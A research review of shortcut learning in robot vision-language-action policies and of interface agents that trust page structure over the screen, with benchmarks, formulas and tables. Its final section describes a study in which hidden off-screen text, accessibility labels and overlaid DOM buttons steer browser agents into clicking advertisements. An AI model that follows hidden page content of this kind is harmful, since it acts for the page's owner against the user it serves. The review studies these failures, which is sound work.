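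### RoboSemanticBench: choosing an object by answering a question

A robot could pass a test that moves the objects just by matching the word "soup" to the right can. *RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of object depend on the answer to a question. The robot might receive "What is 27 minus 17?" and four possible answers, each assigned to a block on the table. It must pick up the block for 10 and place it in a grey zone.

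The questions cover simple arithmetic, school word problems and general knowledge, with four or ten blocks. The block layout varies, so no phrase always goes with the same movement. Yu and colleagues trained nine models on demonstrations with 500 to 10,000 questions, depending on the subject, and ran 500 trials per model on new questions in each of the six conditions.

They separated choosing from grasping with the score

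nSG = (s/g − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where *g* is the share of trials in which the robot grasped any answer block, *s* is the share in which it succeeded with the right one, and *N* is the number of blocks. Random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 1. On arithmetic with four blocks, π0.5 grasped a block in 98.0% of trials and succeeded in 32.8%. It was therefore right in about 33.5% of its grasps, for a score of 0.113.

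The best model, π0.5, grasped a block in 99.7% of trials but succeeded in only 21.8%, averaged over the six conditions. Choosing at random and grasping perfectly would succeed in 17.5%. π0 grasped a block almost as often (98.4%) but succeeded in only 12.7% of trials. Replacing the blocks with everyday objects such as toy cars and shoes hardly changed the results for the two models tested.

Several models scored well below chance, which is odd, because a robot that ignored the question should still score at chance. Part of the reason may be that the benchmark also marks a trial as failed when the robot grasps the right block but doesn't place it, an error unrelated to understanding the question. For one model, QwenGR00T, such errors made up about 4% of the arithmetic trials in which it grasped a block but failed. That share is too small to explain the lowest scores unless other models made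 this error far more often.

To test whether the models failed to work out the answer or failed to act on it, Yu and colleagues trained a version of QwenGR00T to write its reasoning before moving. Average success rose from 10.7% to 16.0%, still below what random choice with perfect grasping would achieve. In 89.9% of the arithmetic trials in which this version grasped a block but failed, its text gave the right answer and the arm took the wrong block. The driving models showed a similar mismatch between text and action. Adding ordinary questions about images to the training reduced average success to 8.2%.

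These results are good evidence that the models' language abilities have little influence on which block the arm takes, but they are weaker evidence of a shortcut. With four equally likely answers, the question carries 2 bits of information about the right block, so a model that ignores it would have a high training loss. The test questions also come from the same sources as the training questions, so a rule that failed on them would be overfitted rather than a shortcut. The models may have memorised which answer goes with each question, or they may never have learned to connect an answer to a block. Success rates on the training questions would help distinguish these explanations, as would trials that directly named the block to pick up.

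## How robot training data and training order create shortcuts

Gerigk and colleagues deliberately filmed each task from its own camera angle to create a shortcut. Large robot datasets can pair tasks with camera angles by accident, because they combine recordings from many laboratories, and each laboratory tends to have its own camera position, furniture and set of tasks.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied how shortcuts arise from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of more than a million robot recordings. In simulation, they told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one part of the collection, while picking up a Coke can occurs only in another part.

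They identify two causes of shortcuts. The first is low diversity within each sub-dataset, meaning that one laboratory's recordings cover few tasks, objects or camera angles. The second is fragmentation, meaning that the sub-datasets have little in common.

### How separate laboratories create a shortcut

Suppose laboratory A films from the left and records only a cup going onto a shelf. Laboratory B films from the right and records only a drawer opening. A robot trained on both sets of recordings can identify the task from the camera angle without using the instruction. It will do well in both laboratories, but if it is told to open the drawer when the camera is on the left, it may reach for the cup.

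Xing and colleagues use *u* for something the task depends on, such as the instruction, and *v* for something incidental, such as the camera angle. They measure the correlation between the two with normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u; v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

This is 0 when *u* and *v* are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The derivation assumes that two sub-datasets contribute equally and that *u* and *v* are independent within each one. If the sub-datasets have no values of *u* or *v* in common, then

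Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂)

In the example, each laboratory has one task and one angle, so every entropy is zero and Ī is 1. If each laboratory instead has four tasks and four angles of its own and records every combination equally often, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3. The angle still identifies the laboratory, but each laboratory has four possible tasks, so the robot needs the instruction to choose among them.

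A second result covers sub-datasets that overlap. For each factor, take the share of each sub-dataset's recordings that have a value found in both, and let *O* be the sum of these four shares. Then

Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − O) / (C + 4 − O)

With complete overlap, *O* is 4 and the limit is zero, but the proof holds only if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose laboratory A uses the left camera 90% of the time and the cup 90% of the time, while B uses each 10% of the time. The formula still gives a limit of zero, but Ī is about 0.32, and a robot that guessed the task from the angle would be right 82% of the time. Overlap removes the correlation only if the laboratories use the tasks, or the angles, in similar proportions.

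The assumption of independence within a sub-dataset can also fail. In one part of OXE, the background changed at about the same times as the task because people were moving around the laboratory. In another, the scene and the task changed together. In a third, the lighting changed occasionally, but this did not create a shortcut because the changes were unrelated to the task.

### Measurements on Open X-Embodiment

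To measure diversity and fragmentation, Xing and colleagues took 27 sub-datasets that other researchers had selected from OXE for their quality. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each recording, and each instruction, into a list of numbers. They then scored the similarity of two such lists, *x* and *y*, as

exp(−t · ‖x − y‖²)

where a larger *t* means that only close matches count. Diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity within a sub-dataset, and disparity is 1 divided by the average similarity between sub-datasets.

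Every sub-dataset was much less diverse than common image collections such as ImageNet, in both its images and its instructions. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The exponential in the diversity score makes these gaps look large, but most of the sub-datasets also contained fewer than ten distinct tasks, which is more direct evidence of low diversity.

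The results for disparity were mixed. OXE's sub-datasets were further apart than the image collections when only close matches counted, but closer together when looser matches counted, because nearly all of them show a robot at an indoor table. The sub-datasets are therefore fragmented in the sense that they look broadly alike but almost never overlap. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

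The instructions differed less between sub-datasets than the images did, since most were about picking up, placing, opening or closing something. Xing and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why policies follow the image over the words. They show that training a simple linear model initially puts more weight on a factor whose values are further apart, though a deep network may behave differently. They did not identify which cues policies trained on OXE rely on, so their measurements show only that the data could produce shortcuts.

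### Varying diversity and fragmentation in simulation

The controlled experiments used ten LIBERO tasks in which the robot moves a bowl from different starting positions to a plate. Xing and colleagues built two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions, and tested each model with the angles swapped between the two. They varied the width of each range of angles (diversity), the distance between the centres of the two ranges (disparity), and the number and layout of the bowl positions.

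The experiments used three models: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a small VLA; and π0. With narrow or widely separated ranges, all three relied completely on the angle and never succeeded. With wider or closer ranges, all three succeeded in some trials. The models stopped following the angle before they became good at the right task, so success rates alone would have missed some of the improvement. More bowl positions helped MiniVLA and π0, which received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

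The experiments don't fully separate the two causes. Widening both ranges around fixed centres also narrows the gap between them. Each added bowl position came with 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data grew too. The researchers also chose camera settings around the point where behaviour changed, so the results show that both causes can matter but not how much they matter in ordinary datasets.

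Greater variety in camera angles made the shortcut worse in one experiment. Xing and colleagues gave every task its own angle, which increased the number of angles from two to ten. This split two sub-datasets into ten, causing MiniVLA's success with unfamiliar pairings of task and angle to fall to zero.

### Bridge recordings and edited images

Xing and colleagues trained π0 on a physical arm with 20 demonstrations of picking up a tissue bag, filmed from the left, and 20 of picking up a snack bag, filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the camera angles. People watched videos of the trials and scored each one 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous movement and 0 for no shortcut.

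| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped angles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two objects, one angle each | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both angles | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |

The recordings of the third object connect the two sub-datasets. They never show the snack bag from the left, which is the combination used in the test. But the left angle now appears with two tasks, so the robot needs the instruction to tell them apart. If the third object made up half of each sub-dataset, Ī would fall from 1 to 0.4.

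The bridge worked better than the generated images, but it required new recordings. The images came from ZeroNVS, a model that predicts how a scene looks from another position, so this method can repair an existing dataset. Both results come from ten trials per condition, and the researchers did not test whether the same number of extra recordings of the original two tasks would have helped.

They also tried swapping objects between images. Software cut the target object out of each picture, filled in the background, pasted a different object in its place and put the original elsewhere in the picture as a distraction. In a physical test where a banana and a watermelon each had their own camera angle and background, this reduced π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. In SimplerEnv, the score fell less, from 1.0 to 0.68. The researchers did not report task success for this method, and they have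 not tried either kind of image editing on a dataset as large as OXE.

Their main advice for new datasets is to vary the relevant and incidental factors independently of each other within each sub-dataset, and to have the most important factors overlap between sub-datasets. Factors that are hard to vary and unimportant for the intended use should stay fixed across all sub-datasets. They cite π0.5 as support, because its developers largely avoided OXE and used more carefully controlled data. But π0.5 learned the camera-angle shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment, so good pretraining data does not seem to protect a model that later trains on a small, confounded dataset.

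### APT: training the action expert before adding language

APT (action expert pretraining) changes the order of training. In most VLAs with an action expert, the vision-language model is pretrained, but the action expert starts from random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that the action expert then learns a vision-only policy, because the image is usually enough to infer the instruction. Its training signal also passes back into the vision-language model and can damage that model's knowledge of language.

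APT splits pretraining into two stages:

1. The action expert learns to predict movements from images alone, while the vision-language model stays frozen. Masks keep the instruction from reaching the action expert, including through the image features.
2. The instruction becomes available, and the action expert doubles from 10 to 20 attention layers. All its layers then train together, with or without the vision-language model.

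In both stages, each layer of the action expert receives features from the vision-language model through a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls their strength. An earlier version of the method, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), kept the vision-only policy frozen in the second stage.

Xu and colleagues begin by training a vision-only policy, which ignores instructions. They reason that once the action expert has learned what it can from images, only the instruction can lower its error further. The same would be true of an ordinary model that had settled into a vision-only policy, so the argument doesn't explain why the order matters. Their experiments are better evidence that it does.

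In the clearest comparison, researchers trained the same model design in either one or two stages. A simulated arm had to pick up a named object and place it in a named container, with the layout and camera angle changing at random.

| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One stage, vision-language model also trained | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
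| Two stages, vision-language model also trained | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |
| One stage, vision-language model protected | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages, vision-language model protected | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |

"Protected" means that the action expert's training signal could not change the vision-language model. Protection alone did not help consistently, and it made performance on new containers much worse. Damage to the vision-language model is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. Two-stage training improved the results in every column. However, its first stage adds 100,000 training steps, and Xu and colleagues do not say whether they trained the one-stage versions longer to compensate.

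In another test, the robot was told to move any one of four cans to a bowl. The one-stage model chose the red can 61% of the time and the black one 36%, while the two-stage model chose each of the four at least some of the time. This fits the idea that the first stage teaches the model a range of possible movements, which it can later choose from based on the instruction.

On LIBERO-PRO, the version of APT that also trains the vision-language model succeeded in about 28% of trials with a new target object in the instruction, averaged over the four suites. LangForce succeeded in 21% and π0.5 in about 1%. When objects swapped places, APT succeeded in 27% of trials, LangForce in 7% and π0.5 in 21%. But *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that π0.5 succeeded in 29.6% of LIBERO-PRO trials with new instructions. Differences in how the two groups trained or tested π0.5 could account for most of APT's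 apparent advantage over it.

Xu and colleagues also compared APT with π0.5 on a physical arm, after training each on 30 demonstrations per task.

| Physical task | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pick and place, familiar objects | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick and place, new objects | 36 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| Pick and place in clutter, all conditions | 43 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Two tasks in one long instruction | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

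The overall differences on both pick-and-place tasks would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00012 and p = 0.008), and so would the difference on the long instruction. The failures on the long instruction were also failures to follow language. In 12 of its 20 trials, π0.5 did the wrong task or switched tasks at the wrong time, and in the other 8 it chose the wrong object or destination. When the researchers gave the two instructions one after the other, the two models did about equally well.

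These physical trials don't isolate the effect of training order, because APT and π0.5 also differ in their vision-language models, pretraining data and ways of representing movement. Comparing APT with a one-stage version of itself on the same arm would have isolated that effect.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, found no benefit from a similar schedule. Their model succeeded in 84.5% of LIBERO trials when they trained only the action expert for 40,000 steps before training the whole model, and in 85.8% without that first stage. This doesn't contradict APT, because their first stage included the instructions and they tested only familiar ones. But it suggests that training the action expert first is not enough to improve performance on familiar instructions.

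### Whether more data solves the problem

More data can increase fragmentation if each new source brings its own incidental cue. With two of the laboratories that each have their own four tasks and four angles, Ī is 1/3, and the recordings cover half of all possible pairings of task and angle. The same calculation for 16 laboratories gives an Ī of 2/3 and covers only a sixteenth of the pairings. Each angle still leaves four possible tasks, so the robot has no more reason to use the instruction, but many more pairings are missing from its training data.

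Wang and colleagues found that adding data sources can reduce performance. They pretrained models on increasingly mixed data, then fine-tuned them on 24 RoboCasa tasks. Pretraining on selected parts of OXE raised success from 45.1% to 54.7%. Adding recordings from other real robots reduced it to 48.8%, and then adding data from simulated and differently controlled robots raised it only to 50.0%. On a physical arm, every pretrained model, including those trained on mixed data, did much better than one without pretraining.

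This fits Xing and colleagues' warning but does not confirm their explanation, because Wang and colleagues measured the robot's success, not which cue it followed. A model may also struggle to combine actions from robots that move differently, even without a misleading cue. *HiMoE-VLA* (2025) supports this alternative. It found that mixing different kinds of robot data harmed standard models, but the same data helped a model with a redesigned part for handling actions.

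Other results are more favourable to large mixtures. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) reports that adding data from other robots improved success on unseen tasks and language following. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), videos of people doing a task did not help models with little or no robot pretraining, but they helped considerably once pretraining was diverse enough. A data source that only confuses a model trained on a small dataset may therefore help one trained on a larger dataset.

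The similarities between the new data and the old also matter. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, fine-tuned π0.5 for a new robot using a small number of its own demonstrations and many from other robots. More variety in camera angles and scenes steadily improved success, but more variety in grippers raised it only from 42% to 44%. Recordings of different robots doing the same task in the same scene helped much more. On physical robots, a mixture with such paired recordings raised success by an average of 22.5% over large unpaired datasets.

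Paired recordings resemble Xing and colleagues' bridge because they give separate sub-datasets a common task and scene. But Yang and colleagues did not test whether paired recordings prevent shortcuts, and they attribute much of the benefit to learning how one robot's movements correspond to another's. Researchers could separate the two effects by training on paired and unpaired data of the same size, then swapping the incidental cues and counting how often the robot does the wrong task.

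## Interface agents that trust the page code over the screen

Laboratories that record robot data can film each task from several angles, so that the camera angle no longer identifies the task. An interface agent's inputs are harder to separate. Software generates both the pixels on the screen and the structure (a text description of what the screen shows) from the same page, so the two usually agree.

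Engineers have good reason to give agents the structure, since it can improve performance. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26% with screenshots alone and 52% when it also received the structure. GPT-5.4 rose from 20% to 40%, though two smaller models did not gain as much. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source agent applications in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*. They found that 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on structure alone and 27% on both. A conflict between screenshot and structure most directly affects the applications that use both.

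### How the screen and the structure drift apart

The page code and the screen can disagree because clocks and prices change between one capture and the next, or because web developers make mistakes. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) gives the example of a checked checkbox whose accessibility label marks it as unchecked.

The structure can also be incomplete. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens used to train interface agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, rising to 73% for input controls.

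Elements that remain in the structure after disappearing from the screen may be less common than the re-annotated Android screens suggested. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang and colleagues had two people check 250 entries that the annotators had flagged as invalid or background. Both judged the element missing in only 114 cases.

Screenshots can mislead an agent too. Shao and colleagues documented a failure in which an agent found the send button in WhatsApp and tried to click it, but the agent's own transparent status window covered the button and received the click. The page can also change while the model chooses an action, which may take several seconds, so both the screenshot and the page structure may be out of date by the time the agent acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes this delay as a security weakness because the agent may act on a page that no longer matches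 what it read.

### The 735 test items

Zhang and colleagues built a conflict test from real screens. Each item has a screenshot, the screen's structure, a marked region and a question about one fact, such as the text on a button. The correct answer is always what a person would read on the screen. In one item, a button reads "Reservations" on the screen but is labelled "Budget Truck" in the edited structure.

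| Kind of item | Number | Source of the conflict |
|---|---:|---|
| Text on web pages | 120 | The researchers replaced the value in the structure with other text from the same page |
| Icons, images and switches on phones | 50 | The edited structure describes the control as a text label |
| Icons and labels in desktop programs | 60 | The edited structure gives the opposite type |
| Live web pages | 225 | None added; the page and its structure already differed |
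| Possibly missing phone elements | 250 | None added; the structure may list something that is not on the screen |
| Visible phone controls | 30 | Included to check ordinary perception |

For the edited items, the researchers ran each model with the screenshot and the structure in agreement, then changed one at a time. They also ran it with only the screenshot, only the structure, and neither. If a model answers "Reservations" when the two agree and "Budget Truck" after the researchers edit the structure, the edit must have changed its answer.

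Two annotators checked the items using only the screenshots and agreed on 88% of them. Their readings matched the intended answer for 94% of the web-text items but 82% to 88% of the desktop ones, where many toolbar buttons have both an icon and a label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models annotated the groups of items added later. Two people did check the missing phone elements, and the researchers scored only the 114 that both confirmed.

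### Calculating the Perception-Fusion Gap

A model that gives the wrong answer during a conflict may simply have misread the screen. The Perception-Fusion Gap excludes such cases. Let *C* be the set of items that the model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. Then

PFG = (items in C that the model answers from the conflicting structure) / (all items in C)

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, answered 86% of the 120 web-text items correctly from the screenshot (about 103). When it also received the conflicting page structure, it switched to the structure's answer on 30% of those 103 items (about 31).

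All seven models had a gap on these items:

| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | Followed the conflicting structure, all items | Perception-Fusion Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
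| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Lucky guesses inflate these figures somewhat. Each question offered two answers, so a model that could read 72% of the items and guessed on the rest would get 86% right. About 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 103 correct answers could therefore be guesses, and it would be sensible for the model to follow the structure on those items. In the worst case, those items would account for more than half of its 31 switches.

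In a stricter check for guessing, the researchers showed the four open models a tight crop of the marked region and recalculated the gap using only the items each model answered correctly from the crop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B now got 93% right, which leaves about 8 possible lucky guesses, and its gap rose to 0.34, or about 38 items. For the other three models, the gap changed by at most 0.06. Guessing therefore cannot explain most of the effect.

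The results were similar when the researchers changed the text in the screenshot but not the structure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the new text on 63% of items, GPT-5.4 on 35% and InternVL3-8B on only 13%.

### Comparison with people and with clearer instructions

Two people also answered 120 of the edited items using both the screenshot and the structure, and they chose the structure's value 3% of the time. The gap between people and models varied by kind of item. On web text, the people followed the structure 5% of the time, compared with 41% to 79% for the models. On phone icons and switches, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and both Qwen models followed it only 2% to 4% of the time, about as rarely as the people did. Zhang and colleagues describe the people's overall rate as far below every model's, but that comparison combines three kinds of item.

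The people may also have had clearer instructions than the models. The researchers describe the people's task as picking the value on the screen, whereas the models' prompt did not say whether to trust the screenshot or the page structure. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative, its gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. A warning that the structure might be out of date reduced the share of answers that followed the structure from 55% to 8%, and placing the image before the structure in the prompt reduced it to 24%. GPT-5.4 can evidently answer from the screen when the two conflict, so the original gap measures what it does when the prompt doesn't specify which source to believe.

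Using the page structure as a backup can be sensible. In another 180 items, the researchers blurred the marked region until it was unreadable. Two open models scored 54% and 59%, close to chance, but reached 95% and 100% when they also received an accurate page structure. The fault is that they also follow the structure when the screen is legible.

Results varied more when the conflict was over icons or widget types. On phone items, five of the seven models answered from the pixels at least 80% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano and OS-Atlas-7B mostly followed the structure, although GPT-5.4-nano could recognise the icons from the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OS-Atlas-7B learned to trust structure because its developers fine-tuned it to act on lists of interface elements. This may be right, but GPT-5.4-nano behaved similarly, and OS-Atlas-7B had one of the smaller gaps on web text.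 Testing the explanation would require a controlled comparison of training methods.

The desktop results require more caution because, for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, much of the apparent reliance on structure came from items with disputed answers. GPT-5.4 followed the structure on 32% of all 60 desktop items, but on only 13% of the 46 whose labels both annotators had confirmed. GPT-4o's rate fell from 23% to 4%.

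### Stale values on live web pages

To test conflicts they had not created, Zhang and colleagues used a crawler to find places on live websites where the page structure and the screen differed. They kept 182 of the 225 items after an audit. In 140 of these, a hidden label or a pop-up description differed from the visible text. The four open models followed the structure on at most 8% of these items.

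The other 42 items contained an outdated value for the field the question asked about, such as a clock or a price. The models followed the structure much more often on these items: 38% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 45% for OS-Atlas-7B, 76% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 88% for InternVL3-8B. The models are therefore most likely to copy text from the structure when it would be a plausible answer.

The exact rates are uncertain because the 42 items come from only 11 sites and the model may have misread the screen in some of the answers counted. Accuracy from the screenshot alone is reported only for all 182 items together (94% to 96%), and tickers and clocks were often the smallest text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misread about 11 of the 182. If all 11 were stale items, misreading could account for most of the 16 answers in which it followed the old value. InternVL3-8B misread only about nine of the 182, so misreading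 could not explain most of its 37 such answers.

The crawler always saved the structure, waited, and then took the screenshot, so the screenshot was newer. The neutral prompt did not tell the models this. If an agent's software captured the screenshot first, copying from the structure would give the more recent value. A timestamp on each source would let the agent judge which one to use.

The 114 missing phone elements don't have this ambiguity, since the question is only whether something is visible. Given both the screenshot and the structure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the missing element as visible in 99% of cases, InternVL3-8B in 94% and OS-Atlas-7B in 75%. Some of these errors were perceptual, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B noticed the absence only 45% of the time from the screenshot alone. But even among the absences each model had noticed from the screenshot, adding the structure reversed 98%, 93%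 and 63% of the answers, respectively.

Qwen3-VL-30B reported only 19% of the missing elements as visible, but it was among the models most affected by conflicting text, so resistance to one kind of conflict evidently doesn't carry over to another.

### Removing the conflicting value

To find out which part of the structure was responsible, Zhang and colleagues altered the internal input of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model converts each token, or piece of text, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers effectively deleted the conflicting value by replacing the embeddings of its tokens with zeros, and left everything else unchanged.

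The deletion test covered the 41 of 53 web-text items on which the model had followed the structure and the value could be located. The deletion changed the answer back to the one on the screen in 63% of these items. Deleting the same number of random tokens from the structure changed the answer in only 3%, and deleting an equally long piece of non-conflicting text changed it in 2%.

This is good evidence that the model had copied its answer from that one value and had enough information from the screen to answer without it. The effect was weaker in other models. Deleting the value restored the pixel answer in 56% of cases for OS-Atlas-7B and 30% for InternVL3-8B, compared with 5% and 8% for random deletion. The replacement values were real text from elsewhere on the same page, so a model might still have found them there after the deletion.

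On the desktop items, deleting the value had only slightly more effect than random deletion (5% against 4%). The question there was whether a control was an icon or a text label, and the model may have inferred the answer from several parts of the description.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how sensitive each answer was to the visual input. The sensitivity was above zero on every item where the model followed the structure, and about as high as on items where it followed the pixels. They conclude that the model processes the visual evidence and then overrides it. The sensitivity result supports this conclusion less strongly than the deletion test does, because almost any input a network processes has some effect on its output.

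### How the agent specifies a click

A wrong belief matters more if the agent acts on it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents do so using AndroidWorld, which runs ordinary phone apps in an emulator, and MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks. The agent received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their text and coordinates, and had to click the element with a given label by answering with its number.

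The researchers then swapped the text of the correct element with that of another element in the list, leaving the screenshot and the coordinates unchanged. Three open models chose the element now listed with the correct text in 80% to 100% of cases. Their clicks were wrong in 91% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 5% when the screen and the list agreed. In a follow-up on the phone emulator, 25 of 36 such clicks opened the wrong page.

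These rates depend on whether the model can match the screenshot to the list of page elements, as well as on which source it relies on. To click correctly, the agent would have to find the label in the screenshot, estimate its position and choose the list entry with matching coordinates, regardless of that entry's text. The models apparently did not do this. When the researchers swapped the coordinates and kept the text correct, the models still chose by text and made almost no errors.

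Changing how the agent gives its answer had a large effect. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to specify its click in four ways on the same 256 AndroidWorld items:

| Form of the answer | Wrong clicks, no conflict | Followed the structure in a conflict | Wrong clicks in a conflict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screen coordinates | 43% | 11% | 50% |
| Element identifier | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| Number in the list | 4% | 90% | 95% |
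| Text label | 2% | 98% | 100% |

UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, two models that specialise in finding elements on a screen, also answer with coordinates. They followed the structure on only 2% to 7% of items, while OS-Atlas-7B, which answered with a list number, followed it on 96% to 97%. When OS-Atlas-7B had to give coordinates instead, its rate fell to 12%, so the form of the answer accounts for most of the difference. But when giving coordinates, OS-Atlas-7B missed its target 77% of the time even without a conflict.

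Whether coordinates are safer therefore depends on how often conflicts occur and how well the model can aim. Let *c* be the share of clicks with a conflict of this kind. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the expected error rates are

coordinates: 0.43(1 − c) + 0.50c

list number: 0.04(1 − c) + 0.95c

The two are equal when *c* is about 0.46, so coordinates would be better only if nearly half of all clicks involved a conflict. The threshold is lower for a specialist model. On the web tasks, UGround-7B missed about 6% of its targets without a conflict and 5% with one. It would do better than OS-Atlas-7B using list numbers once conflicts affected more than about 5% of clicks.

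An agent that has to answer with coordinates can still rely on the page structure instead of the screen. The researchers added an element to the list that did not appear on the screen, then asked the models to click it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked it in 84% of cases and OS-Atlas-7B in every case, even when they had to answer with coordinates. The models could copy the coordinates from the list without finding anything in the picture.

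Agent software often determines whether the model relies on the page code or the screen. Playwright's *Vision Mode* documentation describes a browser-control tool that, by default, identifies page elements by references from a text snapshot of the page. The documentation recommends using coordinates for maps, drawing surfaces and icons that have no accessible name.

A correct reading of the screen does not guarantee a correct click either. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 both what it believed and what it would click. It clicked wrongly on 65% of the items where its stated belief followed the page structure and 26% of those where it followed the pixels. On the rest of both groups, it did not find the target, so a correct belief led to fewer wrong clicks but no correct ones.

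### Recovery after a wrong first step

An agent that clicks on the wrong element might notice the mistake on the next screen and correct itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran 62 short MiniWoB++ tasks per model, with up to six clicks each. They swapped the text only at the first step and kept every later observation accurate. Success rates fell from 77–86% without the swap to 21–29% with it.

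The three models recovered from a wrong first choice in 41% to 63% of cases when the task needed only one correct click, but in at most 3% when it needed two or more.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that one mistaken belief can ruin a whole task, but the result also depends on whether the tasks allowed recovery. Nearly half of the 62 tasks required pressing buttons in a set order, where a wrong first press may leave no way to succeed. The researchers describe the mechanism as entering a branch with no return. They do not report how many tasks a careful agent could still have completed. An agent filling in an online form can often go back, so its recovery rate might be much higher.

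### A prompt cue, a certificate check and a consistency gate

Zhang and colleagues compared three remedies on the same click tasks. The prompt cue tells the agent to prioritize the pixels. The certificate check crops the screenshot around the element the agent has chosen and asks the model whether the crop shows the goal. If it doesn't, the agent refuses to click. The consistency gate makes the same check, but if the check fails, it searches other elements on the screen for one whose pixels show the goal.

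The table gives the range across four open models on the MiniWoB++ items with swapped text. The share of correct clicks is 100% minus the reported error rate.

| Remedy | Clicked the element named by the false text | Refused to click | Clicked the right element | Extra queries per click |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93–98% | 0% | 0–4% | 0 |
| Prompt cue | 92–97% | 0% | 0–5% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 59–77% | 0–4% | 1 |
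| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 0% | 25–44% | 1.8–2.0 |

The prompt cue had almost no effect on the open models' clicks, although a similar cue had nearly closed GPT-5.4's gap when the model only had to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the list numbers, which force the agent back to the false text. This fits the results for different forms of answer, but they didn't test the cue on GPT-5.4's clicks, and GPT-5.4 might have followed it there too.

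The certificate check makes the agent safer but not more useful. It turned most wrong clicks into refusals, which is valuable if a click might send money or delete a file. It also refused some correct clicks, and when there was no conflict, it raised the error rate to 6–10% on MiniWoB++ and as high as 48% on AndroidWorld.

Only the consistency gate substantially increased the number of correct clicks, and it did little harm when the channels agreed. Most clicks were still wrong, even with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the gate worked best. With that model, 44% of clicks went to the correct element, 28% to the one named by the false text and 28% elsewhere.

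The gate was much less effective on AndroidWorld's crowded screens, where it needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per click. The models still chose the falsely named element in 55% to 77% of cases and the right one in only 6% to 32%. The certificate check had reduced such choices of the falsely named element to 14% to 36% on the same items, so the cropped picture often revealed the mistake. The gate's search for another element must often have led back to the same wrong one.

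Both the gate and the certificate check use the coordinates in the structure to decide where to crop, so they would fail if those coordinates were wrong. *Probe to Act* (2026) describes a related approach for browser agents, which matches elements in the page code to the picture while the agent is deciding what to do. This approach is also meant to recover targets that the page code omits, which a check limited to listed elements cannot do.

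### Advertisements with painted and real buttons

An earlier study, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), seems to show the same reliance on page structure. The researchers copied an Austrian newspaper's website and added advertisements for the newspaper's subscriptions. They tested three models through Browser Use, an open-source framework that gives a model access to the page's DOM, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from pixels.

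The researchers first used banner images that linked to the subscription page. They then drew an "Order Now" button into the image, or placed a real DOM button over it. In later tests, they instead added invisible text to the page code. The table shows how many of ten runs ended with a click on a banner.

| Version of the banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Operator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
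| Linked image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Button painted into the image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real DOM button over the image | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Description in an accessibility label | 0 | 4 | 10 | Not tested |
| Hidden text placed outside the visible page | 9 | 10 | 10 | Not tested |

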